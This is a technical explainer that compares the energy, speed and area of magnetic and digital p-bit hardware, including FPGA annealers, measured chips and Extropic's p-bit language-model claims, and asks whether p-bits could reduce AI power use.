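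In the learning test, a network of 32 p-bits had to learn the weights for the same addition table. The version with plain LFSRs visited two incorrect rows more often than the correct ones, while the other two versions came close to the right distribution. The group also trained 5,640 all-digital p-bits on 100 images of handwritten digits. After 1,000 rounds, training accuracy was 100% with Xoshiro and about 40% with LFSRs, even though the LFSR had failed only one of the standard tests for randomness.

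These experiments affect which digital p-bit is a fair choice for the energy comparison. Singh and colleagues argue that a magnetic p-bit should be compared with a digital p-bit that uses a Xoshiro generator. That is reasonable for sampling and learning, but they also say that LFSRs seem good enough for optimization, and the DAC-free team's spin glass test was an optimization task.

The prototype saved no energy. It drew about 30 watts, mostly in the FPGA, and each of its 32 p-bits updated roughly once per millisecond, so each update took about a millijoule. By Singh and colleagues' figures, an FPGA with about 10,000 digital p-bits and no magnets makes 100 billion updates per second at similar power, or 0.3 nanojoules per update, about three million times less. The gap comes from the prototype's small network and slow magnets, so it is a poor basis for estimating how much energy an integrated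 magnetic chip would use.

### Why the study gives 23, 145 and 293 femtojoules

The energy comparison was a separate exercise. The group designed digital p-bits for a 7-nanometer chip process and simulated them transistor by transistor at a billion updates per second:

| Simulated digital circuit | Transistors | Energy per random bit |
|---|---|---|
| LFSR alone | 1,122 | 23 fJ |
| LFSR with lookup table | 5,150 | 145 fJ |
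| Xoshiro with lookup table | about 11,500 | 293 fJ |

The 23 fJ figure is for a bare generator, which cannot adjust its odds and so isn't yet a p-bit. It roughly matches the 20 fJ that the 2019 factoring study reported for digital hardware. The lookup table accounts for most of the increase from 23 fJ to 145 fJ, and the better generator accounts for the further increase to 293 fJ.

The lookup table uses little energy unless the p-bit's input changes. In the simulation, the input changed at every update and stayed just above zero. When it stayed just below zero, the totals fell to 119 fJ with an LFSR and 267 fJ with Xoshiro. Inputs change less often in a cold network, where most p-bits keep the same value, so these figures probably overstate the energy used in the last part of an annealing run.

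The magnetic p-bit in the comparison was the older cell with three transistors and one junction. Singh and colleagues took its energy use from an estimate in the 2019 study rather than simulating it. That estimate was for a junction that fluctuates in about a nanosecond. Their main claim is that the magnetic p-bit uses two orders of magnitude less energy than the digital one, which would put it at around 3 fJ per bit. But the junctions in their prototype fluctuated over milliseconds, more than two million times slower than in the estimate.

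They also put the saving in area at about four orders of magnitude. By their own count, the cell takes up as much space as four transistors, so the ratio is closer to 3,000. That area has no room for a DAC, so the comparison left out whatever circuit supplies the cell's control voltage.

The 100-fold saving may not hold for the DAC-free p-bit. The new design accepts a digital input, which the old cell could not, but it needs a delay circuit that the 2024 comparison didn't include.

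### Slow magnets use more energy per bit

Current flows through a free-running sMTJ all the time, whether or not it flips. A slower junction therefore uses more energy for each fresh random bit. Singh and colleagues project a power of 10 microwatts per magnetic p-bit, based on circuit simulations. A later review that includes Selcuk, Camsari and Fukami among its authors, Kurebayashi, Finocchio and colleagues' *Technical Review of spin-based computing* (2025), gives about 20 microwatts for p-bits with fast junctions. Multiplying these powers by the time between fresh bits gives:

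| Time per fresh bit | Energy at 10 microwatts | Energy at 20 microwatts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 picoseconds | 0.5 fJ | 1 fJ |
| 1 nanosecond | 10 fJ | 20 fJ |
| 5 nanoseconds | 50 fJ | 100 fJ |
| 25 nanoseconds | 250 fJ | 500 fJ |
| 2.4 milliseconds | 24 million fJ | 48 million fJ |

When the magnetic p-bit produces a fresh bit every nanosecond, it uses about 15 to 30 times less energy per bit than the 293 fJ digital one, well short of 100 times less. If it draws 10 microwatts, it saves energy only when a fresh bit takes less than 29 nanoseconds. At 20 microwatts, the limit is 15 nanoseconds. These limits are half as long when the comparison is with the 145 fJ digital version, which is good enough for many optimization problems.

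With control by delays, the earlier example circuit needed about five relaxation times between updates, or about 25 nanoseconds if the relaxation time is 5 nanoseconds. In the 25-nanosecond row, the magnetic part alone would use 250 to 500 fJ per update, about the same as the whole Xoshiro p-bit. A relaxation time of 1 nanosecond would reduce this to 50 to 100 fJ.

Clocked designs can save some of this energy by sending current through the junction only when they read it. The DAC-free p-bits run without a global clock, so their circuits probably have to read the junctions continuously.

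Removing the DAC saves energy only if the delay circuit uses less than the DAC did. An LFSR is mostly a shift register, so its 23 fJ per step is a rough guide to what a register of similar length would use in the same process. The 30-bit register in the earlier example shifts ten times per relaxation time, or 50 times between updates. At 23 fJ per shift, it would use about 1,100 fJ per update, almost four times the figure for the Xoshiro p-bit. The team's real circuit may use far less energy. A chain of inverters, for example, switches only when the signal flips, though long delays need many inverters.

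### Measured chips

*p-Circuits* (Li, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports power measurements for a p-bit chip that contains no magnets. The group, from Purdue University and the startup Ludwig Computing, made the chip in a 65-nanometer process, which is much older than the one used in the 2024 simulations. The chip holds 1,440 p-bits in memory and updates them 72 at a time, so a full sweep takes 20 clock cycles. Each update computes the weighted sum and uses a lookup table and a Xoshiro random number generator.

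At 10 megahertz, the chip makes 720 million updates per second. It draws 328 microwatts while computing, plus 57 microwatts of leakage, which is current that flows even through idle transistors. Dividing the total by the update rate gives 0.54 picojoules per update. Li and colleagues describe this energy as roughly a picojoule.

This figure is less than twice the simulated 293 fJ, although it also includes the weighted sum and the memory. The lower supply voltage partly explains the small difference. Switching energy grows with the square of the voltage, so a circuit at this chip's 0.5 volts needs about half the energy of the same circuit at the 0.7 volts used in the simulations. The problem was also easy to wire because each p-bit had only a few neighbors. More neighbors would mean larger sums and more energy per update.

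One of the group's test problems needed 25,000 sweeps of 1,440 p-bits, or 36 million updates. At the chip's measured power and speed, these updates take 50 milliseconds and use about 19 microjoules.

Li and colleagues only simulated a clockless circuit with sMTJs. Their simulations suggest about 1 fJ per operation, calculated as 20 microwatts times 50 picoseconds. The fastest junctions measured so far take at least 20 times as long to fluctuate, so this estimate is best read as a target. Real magnetic hardware still uses far more energy. The p-bit chip that Yoon and colleagues reported in 2026 comes to 94 pJ per bit, more than 300 times the simulated digital figure, though it was made in an older process.

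None of these measurements compares a DAC-based p-bit with a DAC-free one made on the same process, with the same junctions and update rate. That comparison would be the most relevant to the university's claim.

### How much of a machine's energy can a better p-bit save?

Even a large improvement in one part has a limited effect on the whole machine. If a part accounts for a share *f* of the energy and a new design cuts that part's energy by a factor of *s*, then

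new total = (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*) × old total

Suppose DACs take 30% of a machine's energy and the new control circuit needs a hundredth as much. The new total is 1 − 0.30 + 0.003 = 0.703 of the old one, a saving of about 30%. Making the control circuit completely free would add only another 0.3 percentage points. Here are the savings for other cases (all the shares are hypothetical):

| Share of energy in DACs | Half the energy (*s* = 2) | A tenth (*s* = 10) | A hundredth (*s* = 100) |
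|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9% | 9.9% |
| 30% | 15% | 27% | 29.7% |
| 50% | 25% | 45% | 49.5% |
| 70% | 35% | 63% | 69.3% |

The share usually matters more than the improvement. With a share of 30%, raising *s* from 10 to 100 saves less than 3 more percentage points. If the delay circuit needed twice the energy of the DAC, *s* would be 0.5 and the machine's total would rise by 30%.

The DACs' real share of a p-bit machine's power is uncertain. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the weighted sums use at least half of the power, which would leave less than half for the DACs, since the p-bits use some too. The chip by Li and colleagues uses about 70% of its power in its p-bit circuits, but this doesn't contradict the estimate, because those circuits also compute the sums.

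Projections for very large machines show a similar split. Kurebayashi and colleagues estimate that a million fast p-bits would use 20 watts, the analog circuits that compute the sums would use a similar amount, and the complete system would use less than 100 watts. They expect power to be the main obstacle to putting more than a million p-bits on one chip. These estimates assume analog sums, which can feed a voltage-controlled p-bit directly. The DAC-free design would be most useful in a machine with digital sums, which would have a different power budget.

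The formula also assumes that the new machine needs as many updates as the old one. Onizawa and Hanyu found that networks with coarse inputs can often recover the lost quality by annealing longer, which uses more energy. A saving of 30% per update disappears if the machine needs about 43% more updates. The success rate can matter even more. On identical hardware, a problem solved in 1% of runs takes about 66 times as much energy as one solved in 50%.

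For this reason, Li and colleagues propose comparing machines by energy per update, for a given number of inputs per p-bit. This keeps a clever algorithm or an easy problem from making the hardware look better than it is. But the DAC-free design also changes how p-bits take turns updating and how the network cools, so a fair test would need to measure both energy per update and energy per solved problem.

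Some of those changes could save energy that wouldn't show up in a measurement of a single p-bit. Self-coloring should reduce the need for a clock network, and annealing by delay avoids rewriting the weights. Avoiding the rewrites probably saves little on a problem like the spin glass, because the earlier 100-step cooling schedule took only about 130,000 weight changes, while 10,000 sweeps of the same 512 units take more than five million updates. The saving would be larger if the weights had to come from a separate memory chip, since moving data between chips takes far more energy than reading it locally.

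## Can ordinary digital chips do the same work without magnets?

Ordinary digital chips can do the same work for most of the test problems so far. A digital p-bit adds up its inputs, looks up the matching probability and compares it with a pseudorandom number, which comes from a fixed formula but looks random. It needs no magnet or DAC, and existing chip factories can make it.

Camsari's group and engineers from Siemens built the largest machine of this kind. Navid Anjum Aadit, who led the hardware work, is also second author on the DAC-free paper, so some of the same researchers are pursuing both approaches.

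### A million p-bits on 18 FPGAs

The machine has one million p-bits in a 100×100×100 grid, each linked to its nearest neighbors. The grid is too big for one FPGA, so software divides it among 18 of them, with about 55,600 p-bits on each. Every p-bit updates a million times per second, for a total of 10¹² updates per second. Graph coloring keeps linked p-bits from updating at the same time.

During a run, each FPGA keeps its weights in memory beside the update circuits, because fetching them from separate memory chips could limit the speed. If a link crosses from one FPGA to another, both store a copy of its weight, so they only need to exchange the current states of the p-bits along their borders, at one bit per p-bit.

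### Late messages between chips

The wires between FPGAs are much slower than the circuits inside them. To study the effect, Camsari's group used a smaller machine with six FPGAs in a row, which holds 50,653 p-bits and draws 150 to 180 watts. On this machine, the group could set the communication rate and the update rate separately. The important quantity is

*η* = communication rate / update rate

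This ratio is the number of bits that one wire can carry in the time a p-bit takes to update once. The group derived a value that guarantees that border states arrive in time:

*η* needed = 2 × colors × (border states × hops / wires)

The factor of 2 allows for packing and unpacking the data. On the six-FPGA machine, the worst case is the traffic between the fourth and sixth FPGAs, where 660 border states take two hops over a route with only 26 wires at its narrowest point. With three colors, the formula gives a ratio of 305. In the experiment, the answers stopped improving at a ratio of about 300.

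With wires running at 100 megahertz, a ratio of 305 limits each p-bit to about 330,000 updates per second, although the update circuits can do 50 million. If the circuits run faster than this limit, p-bits near a border often use old states of their neighbors.

The group measured the damage with residual energy, the gap per p-bit between the final energy and the lowest energy known for the problem. It falls as a power of the number of sweeps:

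residual energy ∝ sweeps^(−*κ*)

At 100,000 updates per second, *κ* was 0.264, and halving the residual energy took about 14 times as many sweeps. At 50 million updates per second, *κ* fell to 0.229, and halving it took about 21 times as many. But each sweep was 500 times shorter, so the fast setting still reached a residual energy of 0.07 about 410 times faster than the slow one, and 0.002 about 62 times faster. Its advantage shrinks at lower target energies because each further halving multiplies the number of sweeps by more at the fast setting.

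Tripling the speed of the million-p-bit machine gave a smaller benefit. The faster machine reached a residual energy of 0.05 in about a third of the time and 0.01 in a little under half the time. The group estimates that the advantage disappears at about 0.004.

A control experiment supports the explanation that old information caused the slower progress per sweep. When the group disconnected the six FPGAs, each solved its own part of the grid equally well at every speed, so the update circuits weren't making mistakes.

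The formula can greatly overestimate the ratio needed, though. For a different network with up to 15 links per p-bit, it gave a ratio of 240, but *κ* was already close to normal at about 0.005.

The six FPGAs have independent clocks, so two linked p-bits on different FPGAs sometimes update at the same moment. This can affect only the 2.5% to 3.6% of links that run between FPGAs. The group writes that the self-colored p-bits in the DAC-free design also "tolerate occasional simultaneous updates", so self-coloring apparently makes such updates rare but doesn't rule them out.

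Most of this evidence is about finding low energies, but the group also ran one sampling test, with 14,208 p-bits whose links all favored agreement. Three FPGAs started with every p-bit at +1 and three with every p-bit at −1. Without communication, they stayed that way. At every ratio from 0.012 up, the network reached at least 90% of the correct average magnetization within a million sweeps, though it took longer when communication was slow. This is encouraging, but a network with the right average can still visit individual configurations with the wrong frequencies.

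### Max-Cut and satisfiability

Besides spin glasses, Camsari's group ran a well-known Max-Cut problem with 20,000 nodes on the six-FPGA machine. The machine found a cut of 14,060 in 14% of trials and 14,058 in another 70%. Other researchers had already proved with an exact solver that 14,060 is the maximum. An algorithm called Cosm had found the same cut first, so the machine matched the best software result on this problem.

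The search used parallel tempering with 40 copies of the network. The copies didn't all fit on the FPGAs at once, so the machine ran them one after another while an ordinary computer determined which copies should swap.

The group also ran the 18-FPGA machine on a satisfiability problem with 13,042 yes-or-no variables and 55,558 conditions, each of the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Translating it into an Ising model took 250,011 p-bits, about 19 per variable, partly because the network needs several copies of each variable to keep the number of links per p-bit small. The best run took a billion sweeps, or about 33 minutes, and left 142 conditions unmet. A GPU running the same method left 150, and random guessing would leave about 6,900. The group chose a problem of the hardest kind, and it may be impossible to meet every condition.

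### Time and energy against a GPU

Camsari's group compared both machines with an NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada, a high-end graphics processor. The target was a residual energy of 0.005. The million-unit grid has about 3 million links, and at that energy about 2,500 more of them are violated than in the best known answer.

| Machine | Time per sweep | Sweeps needed | Time to target | Power | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
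| **50,653 units** | | | | | |
| GPU | 9.39 μs | 1.4 million | 13.3 s | 148 W | 2,000 J |
| Six FPGAs, slow | 10 μs | 1.8 million | 18.3 s | 151 W | 2,800 J |
| Six FPGAs, fast | 0.02 μs | 9 million | 0.18 s | 170 W | 31 J |
| **1,000,000 units** | | | | | |
| GPU | 20 μs | 1.0 million | 19.6 s | 297 W | 5,800 J |
| 18 FPGAs, 1 million updates per second | 1 μs | 1.1 million | 1.13 s | 1,440 W | 1,600 J |
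| 18 FPGAs, 3 million updates per second | 0.33 μs | 2.3 million | 0.78 s | 1,450 W | 1,100 J |

(The sweeps are the time to target divided by the time per sweep.)

The fast six-FPGA setting is 73 times faster than the GPU and uses 64 times less energy. On the larger problem, the 18 FPGAs are 17 to 25 times faster and use 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy. These figures depend on several conditions.

These figures leave out setup time. Loading a new million-unit problem takes 2 seconds on the FPGAs, which is longer than the search, and 1.2 seconds on the GPU. For a single run on a new problem, the speedup falls to 6.6 to 7.5 times. If both machines also drew their full power during setup, the energy saving would fall to about 1.4 to 1.5 times. On the smaller problem, setup reduces the speedup from 73 times to 20. Setup time matters much less to someone who runs the same problem many times.

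The choice of GPU code matters at least as much. The group's code handles any sparse network and takes 20 picoseconds per update on the million-unit grid. Specialized code for cubic grids with weights of +1 and −1 takes 3 to 5 picoseconds on a much older GPU. If the newer GPU ran one search at that speed and the same power, the FPGAs at a million updates per second would be only 2.6 to 4.3 times faster and would use more energy. The group considers its code the fairer baseline because the FPGA machine can also run other networks. That is reasonable for a general-purpose machine, but anyone who only wanted to solve these grids would use the specialized code.

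The 73-fold speedup is also partly due to the problem's small size, which leaves much of the GPU idle. The GPU makes 5.4 billion updates per second on the smaller grid and 50 billion on the larger one. The GPU could probably run several independent searches at once in little more time than one takes.

Memory also doesn't explain much of the gap at this size. The machine keeps weights beside the update circuits to avoid moving them, but the group notes that the 3 million weights take up only about 3 megabytes at 8 bits each. That fits in a modern GPU's fast on-chip memory, or cache. The design should have a bigger advantage on problems whose weights don't fit in cache.

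Finally, the GPU's power was measured, while the FPGA figures in the table come from the design software's reports. About 49 of the 80 watts per large FPGA are static power, which the chip draws even when its circuits aren't switching. A chip built only for p-bits would waste far less power.

### A projected 7-nanometer chip

To estimate how much less, Camsari's group laid out a block of 8,442 digital p-bits using a predictive 7-nanometer design kit. The block takes up 0.66 square millimeters and draws 248 milliwatts when every p-bit updates 100 million times per second, or 0.29 picojoules per update.

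Six such blocks would hold the 50,653-unit problem. Their circuits would draw about 1.5 watts, and the links between them would draw more, another 2 to 4 watts. With the links at 4 watts, the system would reach the target in 15 milliseconds using 0.083 joules, 24,000 times less energy than the GPU. Nobody has made this chip, and the projection assumes that each sweep advances the search as much as it does on the slow FPGA setting.

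Still, the projection weakens an argument the same laboratory made for magnets. Singh and colleagues wrote in their 2023 preprint that purely digital machines would be "prohibitive" beyond a million p-bits, and elsewhere in it they put the limit at 10,000 to 50,000. By simple scaling, a million of the newer digital p-bits would draw 29 watts and fit in 78 square millimeters, an ordinary size for a chip.

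The circuit uses little energy partly because the problem is easy. The weights are all +1 or −1 and the temperature schedule moves in convenient steps, so the circuit can use inputs in steps of 0.5 without rounding. It also uses LFSRs, which are simple random number generators that are good enough for optimization. Problems with finer weights would need larger circuits.

### Smaller digital annealers

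A machine can also save power by doing less at once. *Energy-Efficient p-Bit-Based Fully-Connected Quantum-Inspired Simulated Annealer* (Onizawa, Kubuta and colleagues, 2026) describes an FPGA design that updates a network's units one by one. It runs 20 linked copies of the network in parallel and gradually strengthens the links between them, which pulls the copies toward a common answer.

On an 800-node Max-Cut problem, the design reached 99% of the best known cut on average. It took 12 milliseconds at 0.091 watts, using 1.1 millijoules. An earlier FPGA design took only 1 millisecond but drew 2.1 watts, so it used about twice the energy. The power figure for the new design is an estimate from design software. The group also reports using more than 99.99% less energy than a GPU, but bases this on the GPU's nominal power of 450 watts.

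"Fully connected" means every node can link to every other, but the 12-millisecond result is for a network with four links per node. Each extra link adds a clock cycle. The same run with all 799 links per node would take about 1.9 seconds, by the group's timing formula.

Graph coloring can't speed up such dense networks, so *pc-COP* (Magar, Bharathan and Banerjee, 2025) used a different method for its 2,048 fully connected p-bits on one FPGA. While the circuit is computing the first p-bit's new state, it calculates two results for the second, one for each state the first might take, and then keeps the one that applies. This gives the same answer as updating the p-bits one at a time, and extending the idea made the machine four times faster. On average, its cuts were nearly 99% as large as the best known. The team also replaced the tanh curve with a straight line cut off at both ends, which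 saved circuitry without making the cuts worse, though it would be less suitable for sampling.

Dividing power by update rate puts the machines on a common scale:

| Machine | Energy per update | Source of the power figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPU, million-unit grid | 5,900 pJ | measured |
| 18 FPGAs, 1 million updates per second | 1,440 pJ | design software |
| Onizawa and colleagues' FPGA annealer | 137 pJ | design software |
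| Six FPGAs, 50 million updates per second | 67 pJ | design software |
| Projected 7-nanometer chip with links | 1.1 pJ | design software |
| The 65-nanometer chip by Li and colleagues | 0.54 pJ | measured |

The 65-nanometer chip uses the least energy despite its older manufacturing process, partly because it runs at low voltage and all its p-bits are on one chip. Updates on different machines don't do equal amounts of work, so small differences in this table mean little. The gap between FPGAs and dedicated chips is too large for this difference in work to explain.

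### Chips without magnets that still need converters

An earlier chip from the University of California, Berkeley, took its randomness from electrical noise. *PASS* (Patel, Canoza and colleagues, 2024) describes the chip's 256 p-bits, made in a 14-nanometer process. Each p-bit amplifies the noise of a tiny diode and compares it with the p-bit's input. The design uses no magnets and no central clock for the updates, but it is partly analog. A digital circuit adds up the weights, and a DAC in every p-bit turns the sum into a voltage.

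This chip provides some of the rare evidence on how much area and power a DAC uses. The DAC takes up more area than any other part of the p-bit because it needs large capacitors. But the noise circuits use most of the power because they run constantly, while the DAC uses power mainly when its input changes. In a design like this, removing the DAC would save a lot of space but probably little energy.

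The Berkeley chip was also fast enough for stale inputs to be a problem. Its p-bits could flip about every 6.7 nanoseconds, and a new state took about 2 nanoseconds to affect a neighbor. In simulations, the group had found that the time between flips should be at least five times the delay to keep the probabilities accurate, but on the chip it was only 3.3 times. The chip still solved its test problems, though the group recommends a higher ratio for a redesign.

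Patel and colleagues report that their chip used 23,400 times less energy than a processor to generate images of handwritten digits. The chip was 180 times faster, and its power, estimated by simulation, was 57 milliwatts, compared with 7 watts for the processor. The comparison used a single processor core, so it gives little idea of how the chip would perform against a GPU or a good digital p-bit chip.

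*A CMOS Probabilistic Computing Chip With in-situ Hardware Aware Learning* (Jhonsa, Whitehead and colleagues, 2025) describes a UCSB chip that uses pseudorandom numbers and fits 440 p-bits into 0.44 square millimeters. The chip saves space by adding up the inputs as electric currents, but it still needs DACs for both the weights and the random numbers. Its analog parts don't match exactly, so the team compensated for the mismatch while training the network. Camsari is a co-author of this paper too.

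### What magnets would still add

A good pseudorandom generator seems to be enough for this work, though magnets offer true randomness. Yang and colleagues argue that true randomness helps a search escape traps, but they didn't compare it with good pseudorandom numbers. In the sampling and learning tests by Singh and colleagues, the pseudorandom generator Xoshiro did about as well as LFSRs driven by magnets. Camsari's group used plain LFSRs for its optimization runs but switched to a better pseudorandom generator for the sampling test.

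The need for high-quality random numbers also varies within sampling. *Probabilistic computing with p-bits* (2021) suggests that poor random numbers may be enough for simple numerical integration, while working out correlations in a Bayesian network may need better ones. Pseudorandom numbers also let an engineer repeat a run exactly, which Onizawa and colleagues relied on to check their hardware against software.

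The better argument for magnets is that they could provide good randomness using little energy. In simulations by Singh and colleagues, an LFSR used 23 femtojoules per number, and replacing it with Xoshiro added about 148 femtojoules. The projected 7-nanometer chip has LFSRs and uses about 290 femtojoules per update, so a random source that used no energy would save only about 8%. With Xoshiro, an update would take about 440 femtojoules, and the same source would save almost 40%. These estimates are rough because the two designs differ in speed and precision.

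Real magnets use energy too, however. At 25 nanoseconds per update, a junction would use 250 to 500 femtojoules, more than the roughly 170 that Xoshiro needs. A junction five times faster would save energy if the delay circuit didn't use up the saving.

Speed points the same way. The slower junction would allow 40 million updates per second, compared with 100 million for the projected digital p-bit.

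Magnets have a clearer advantage in area. An sMTJ can sit in the layers above the transistors, while a Xoshiro generator takes thousands of transistors for each p-bit. *Metrics for spin-based computing* (2025) suggests replacing the random number generators in otherwise digital machines with sMTJs, and the DAC-free p-bit comes close to this. But digital designers can save area too. On the UCSB chip, each group of eight p-bits shares one 32-bit LFSR. Half of the p-bits read its numbers forward and half backward, and the team noticed no loss of performance.

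Most performance claims for magnetic machines are still projections. Yang and colleagues estimate from tests with short pulses that a machine with their high-barrier junctions could be 10 times faster than a GPU and use a tenth of the energy. Their comparison uses an older GPU, the NVIDIA V100, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for the FPGAs. But FPGA machines have already achieved speedups of that size in hardware, and building the same designs as custom chips would avoid the inefficiency of reconfigurable ones.

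## Would this cut the power used by today's AI?

The design would probably not cut it by much. Chatbots and image generators use most of their energy to multiply large matrices and move data, while p-bits speed up random sampling. A more efficient p-bit saves power only in AI models that do a lot of sampling, and the most widely used models do very little.

According to Perkowitz in *The physics of novel computation*, matrix multiplication is the main computational work in training a large language model, and moving data between processor and memory can use more energy than the processing itself. A chatbot generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the hardware fetches the model's weights from memory and performs about two arithmetic operations per weight. These operations produce a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks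 one at random.

A language model with a billion weights, small by current standards, needs about two billion operations and one random draw per token. Even if the draw used as much energy as a thousand operations, eliminating that energy use would save only about one part in two million. Image generators need more random numbers because they start from an image of pure noise. But they then run a large neural network many times to remove the noise, and the network uses almost all the energy.

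### Models that need many random samples

The Boltzmann machine is the best fit, because its units follow the p-bit rule exactly. It is an energy-based model, meaning that it learns to give low energy to configurations that resemble its training data. Training compares how often two units agree in the data with how often they agree when the network runs freely:

change in *W*ᵢⱼ = *ε* × (average of *m*ᵢ*m*ⱼ in the data − average of *m*ᵢ*m*ⱼ in the network)

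The learning rate *ε* sets the size of each step. The earlier network has two p-bits, A and B, with a weight of 0.5. If A and B agree in 90% of the training examples, the average of their product in the data is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In the network they agree 73.1% of the time, so the average is 0.46. With *ε* = 1, the weight rises by 0.34 to 0.84, and the p-bits now agree 84% of the time. The next step raises the weight to 0.95. The steps shrink as the weight approaches 1.10, where the p-bits agree 90% of the time, as in the data.

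The p-bits run the network and produce the samples. Conventional hardware stores the training examples, averages the products, calculates the changes and writes the new weights. In a large Boltzmann machine, sampling is usually the slow part, because every change to the weights requires new samples.

Bayesian inference also needs many random numbers. A Bayesian neural network has a range of plausible values for each weight. To answer a question, the computer draws a value for every weight, runs the network, and repeats this several times. If the answers vary widely, the result is uncertain. With a million weights and 20 runs, this takes 20 million random numbers for 20 million multiplications, so an efficient random source could save a significant amount of power. *Probabilistic Memory for Trustworthy Edge Intelligence* (Pei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists measuring uncertainty, reconstructing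 data and protecting privacy among the uses of such computation in AI that runs on local devices.

These weights usually follow a bell curve, but a p-bit gives only 0 or 1. Spintronics-Info's *Researchers develop spintronics platform for energy-efficient generative AI* describes a "Gaussian" version that researchers at Tohoku and UCSB have developed to get around this limit.

Stochastic neural networks, whose neurons switch on at random, are another candidate. Bunaiyan and colleagues designed p-bits that imitate three common types of neuron, including the ReLU, whose output is zero for negative inputs and rises in proportion to positive ones. Their FPGA versions share random number generators, so they needed only about a tenth of the hardware of conventional digital p-bits. The researchers expect this to save power too, but have not yet analyzed it.

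### Image generation with a chain of Boltzmann machines

Boltzmann machines have a basic problem as image generators, because sampling takes longer the better the model fits the data. A model of dogs and airplanes should give low energy to pictures of either and high energy to everything in between. To get from a dog to an airplane, Gibbs sampling has to cross that high-energy region, as in the three-p-bit trap.

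Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, proposed a way to avoid this problem. They work mainly at Extropic, a US startup that builds p-bits from ordinary transistors, without magnets. Their design chains up to eight Boltzmann machines, each removing some of the noise from an image. Each machine makes only a modest change, so its traps stay shallow.

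They simulated the design on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, reduced to black and white. A typical machine in the chain is a grid of 70×70 p-bits that runs for 250 sweeps, and each update should take about 2 femtojoules. For a chain of eight, that gives

8 × 250 × 4,900 × 2 femtojoules ≈ 20 nanojoules per image

The group estimates that this is about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU needs for images of similar quality. The GPU estimate uses the manufacturer's efficiency figure, which overstates the GPU's efficiency. The 2 femtojoules are less certain because Extropic had built and tested only the random-number circuit, as The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use* noted when the work appeared in a journal in 2026. For its later Z1 chip, the company assumes 13 femtojoules per sample, which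 would reduce the gain to about 1,500 times.

Scaling up is a bigger concern. Adding hidden p-bits, which don't represent pixels, improved the images only when each p-bit also had enough links, and wider networks needed longer sampling. Jelinčič and colleagues write that it would be "naive" to expect a hardware-friendly network to handle arbitrarily complex data by itself. For small color photographs, they used simulated p-bits to generate bits and a conventional neural network to translate between bits and images. A standard image generator needed a network about ten times larger than the hybrid's decoder, the part that turns bits into images, to match the hybrid's image quality. This suggests that p-bits could do part of an image generator's work, with matrix multiplication still used for the rest.

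### A language model for p-bits

In September 2026, Extropic applied its hardware to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) describes a family of transformer-like models for the Z1 chip and claims energy savings of more than 100 times over GPUs. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) specifies that the chip has 269,568 p-bits, each linked to 16 others, and draws less than one watt. The company has finished the design for manufacture and plans to give early users access in 2027.

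A transformer works with numbers such as 0.46, but a p-bit's output is always −1 or +1. Extropic therefore averages many samples of the output. Under the p-bit rule, this average is the tanh of the p-bit's input, and many artificial neurons also use tanh. A p-bit can therefore act as a neuron, with its links carrying the weights and its average giving the neuron's output.

Each input to that neuron uses four p-bits, which count for 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. Together they can represent 16 values in a single sample, and averaging several samples gives values in between. Since a p-bit has only 16 links, each neuron can take four inputs. A neuron in an ordinary layer of the same width would take 512.

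An FPGA next to the Z1 does the rest. Standard transformers use a step called attention to compare each token with all the earlier ones. Extropic replaced it with a method based on running totals, which the FPGA calculates. The FPGA also averages the p-bit samples, adds each block's input to its output, and performs the final readout, which turns 512 numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These are the company's energy estimates for a small four-layer model:

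| Work | Hardware | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse layers with tanh | Z1 | 8.74 nanojoules |
| Running totals, additions and other digital work | FPGA | 285.78 nanojoules |
| Final readout | FPGA | about 136,000 nanojoules |

### What the 100-fold saving compares

The claimed saving leaves out the readout on both sides. It compares the first two rows, a total of 0.29 microjoules, with the same layers on an H100, an NVIDIA data-center GPU. The result depends heavily on the GPU's utilization, the share of its theoretical peak speed that it reaches:

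| H100 utilization | H100 energy without readout | Claimed gain | H100 energy with readout | Gain with readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40.9 microjoules | 139× | 132 microjoules | 0.97× |
| 50% | 8.17 microjoules | 28× | 26 microjoules | 0.19× |
| 100% | 4.09 microjoules | 14× | 13 microjoules | 0.10× |

(The last two columns apply Extropic's energy per H100 operation to a readout with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.)

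With the readout included, the saving disappears at 10% GPU utilization. At full utilization, Extropic's system would use about ten times as much energy as the GPU. Extropic estimates that typical utilization for large language models is about 40%, but expects lower utilization for very sparse models like its own.

The company could send the readout to a GPU instead. At 10% utilization, the combined system would then use about 31% less energy than the GPU alone. The readout also makes up an unusually large share of this model's weights, about 69%, because the model is so small. In GPT-2-XL, OpenAI's largest model of 2019, the share is only about 5%.

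Extropic projected all the energy figures for Z1 from its experiments with similar p-bits in an earlier prototype, and left out the energy for moving data between the Z1 and the FPGA. In its comparison with the H100, the GPU processes every layer as if all the links existed, so over 99% of the multiplications in those layers are by zero. A smaller conventional model might predict text equally well with far fewer operations.

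On the other hand, the energy assumed per H100 operation is low, which favors the GPU. At the chip's 700-watt limit, that figure implies about 4,000 trillion operations per second, a rate the H100 can reach only with 8-bit numbers and a special sparse format.

A more efficient p-bit, such as a DAC-free magnetic one, would hardly help this system. The FPGA uses 97% of the energy even without the readout, so if the Z1's sampling took no energy, the claimed gain would rise only from 139 to 143 times.

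Extropic's best models also predict text less accurately than GPT-2-small, another 2019 model. Their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was about 4.3, compared with 3.4 for GPT-2-small. A loss of 4.3 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 74 equally likely tokens, while 3.4 corresponds to 30. Extropic's extrapolation suggests that matching GPT-2-small would take almost 50 times as much training computation as the runs at the end of its measured trend.

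Other researchers can check the text quality because Extropic released its training recipes and the weights of one model. They can't independently measure the energy use until the chip is available.

### Why averaging is expensive

The average of *N* independent samples has a typical error of

error = *σ* / √*N*

where *σ* is the typical spread of a single sample. For a p-bit with an input of 0.5, the true average is 0.46 and *σ* is 0.89. Extropic's energy estimate assumes 32 samples per layer, which gives an error of 0.16, about a third of the value itself.

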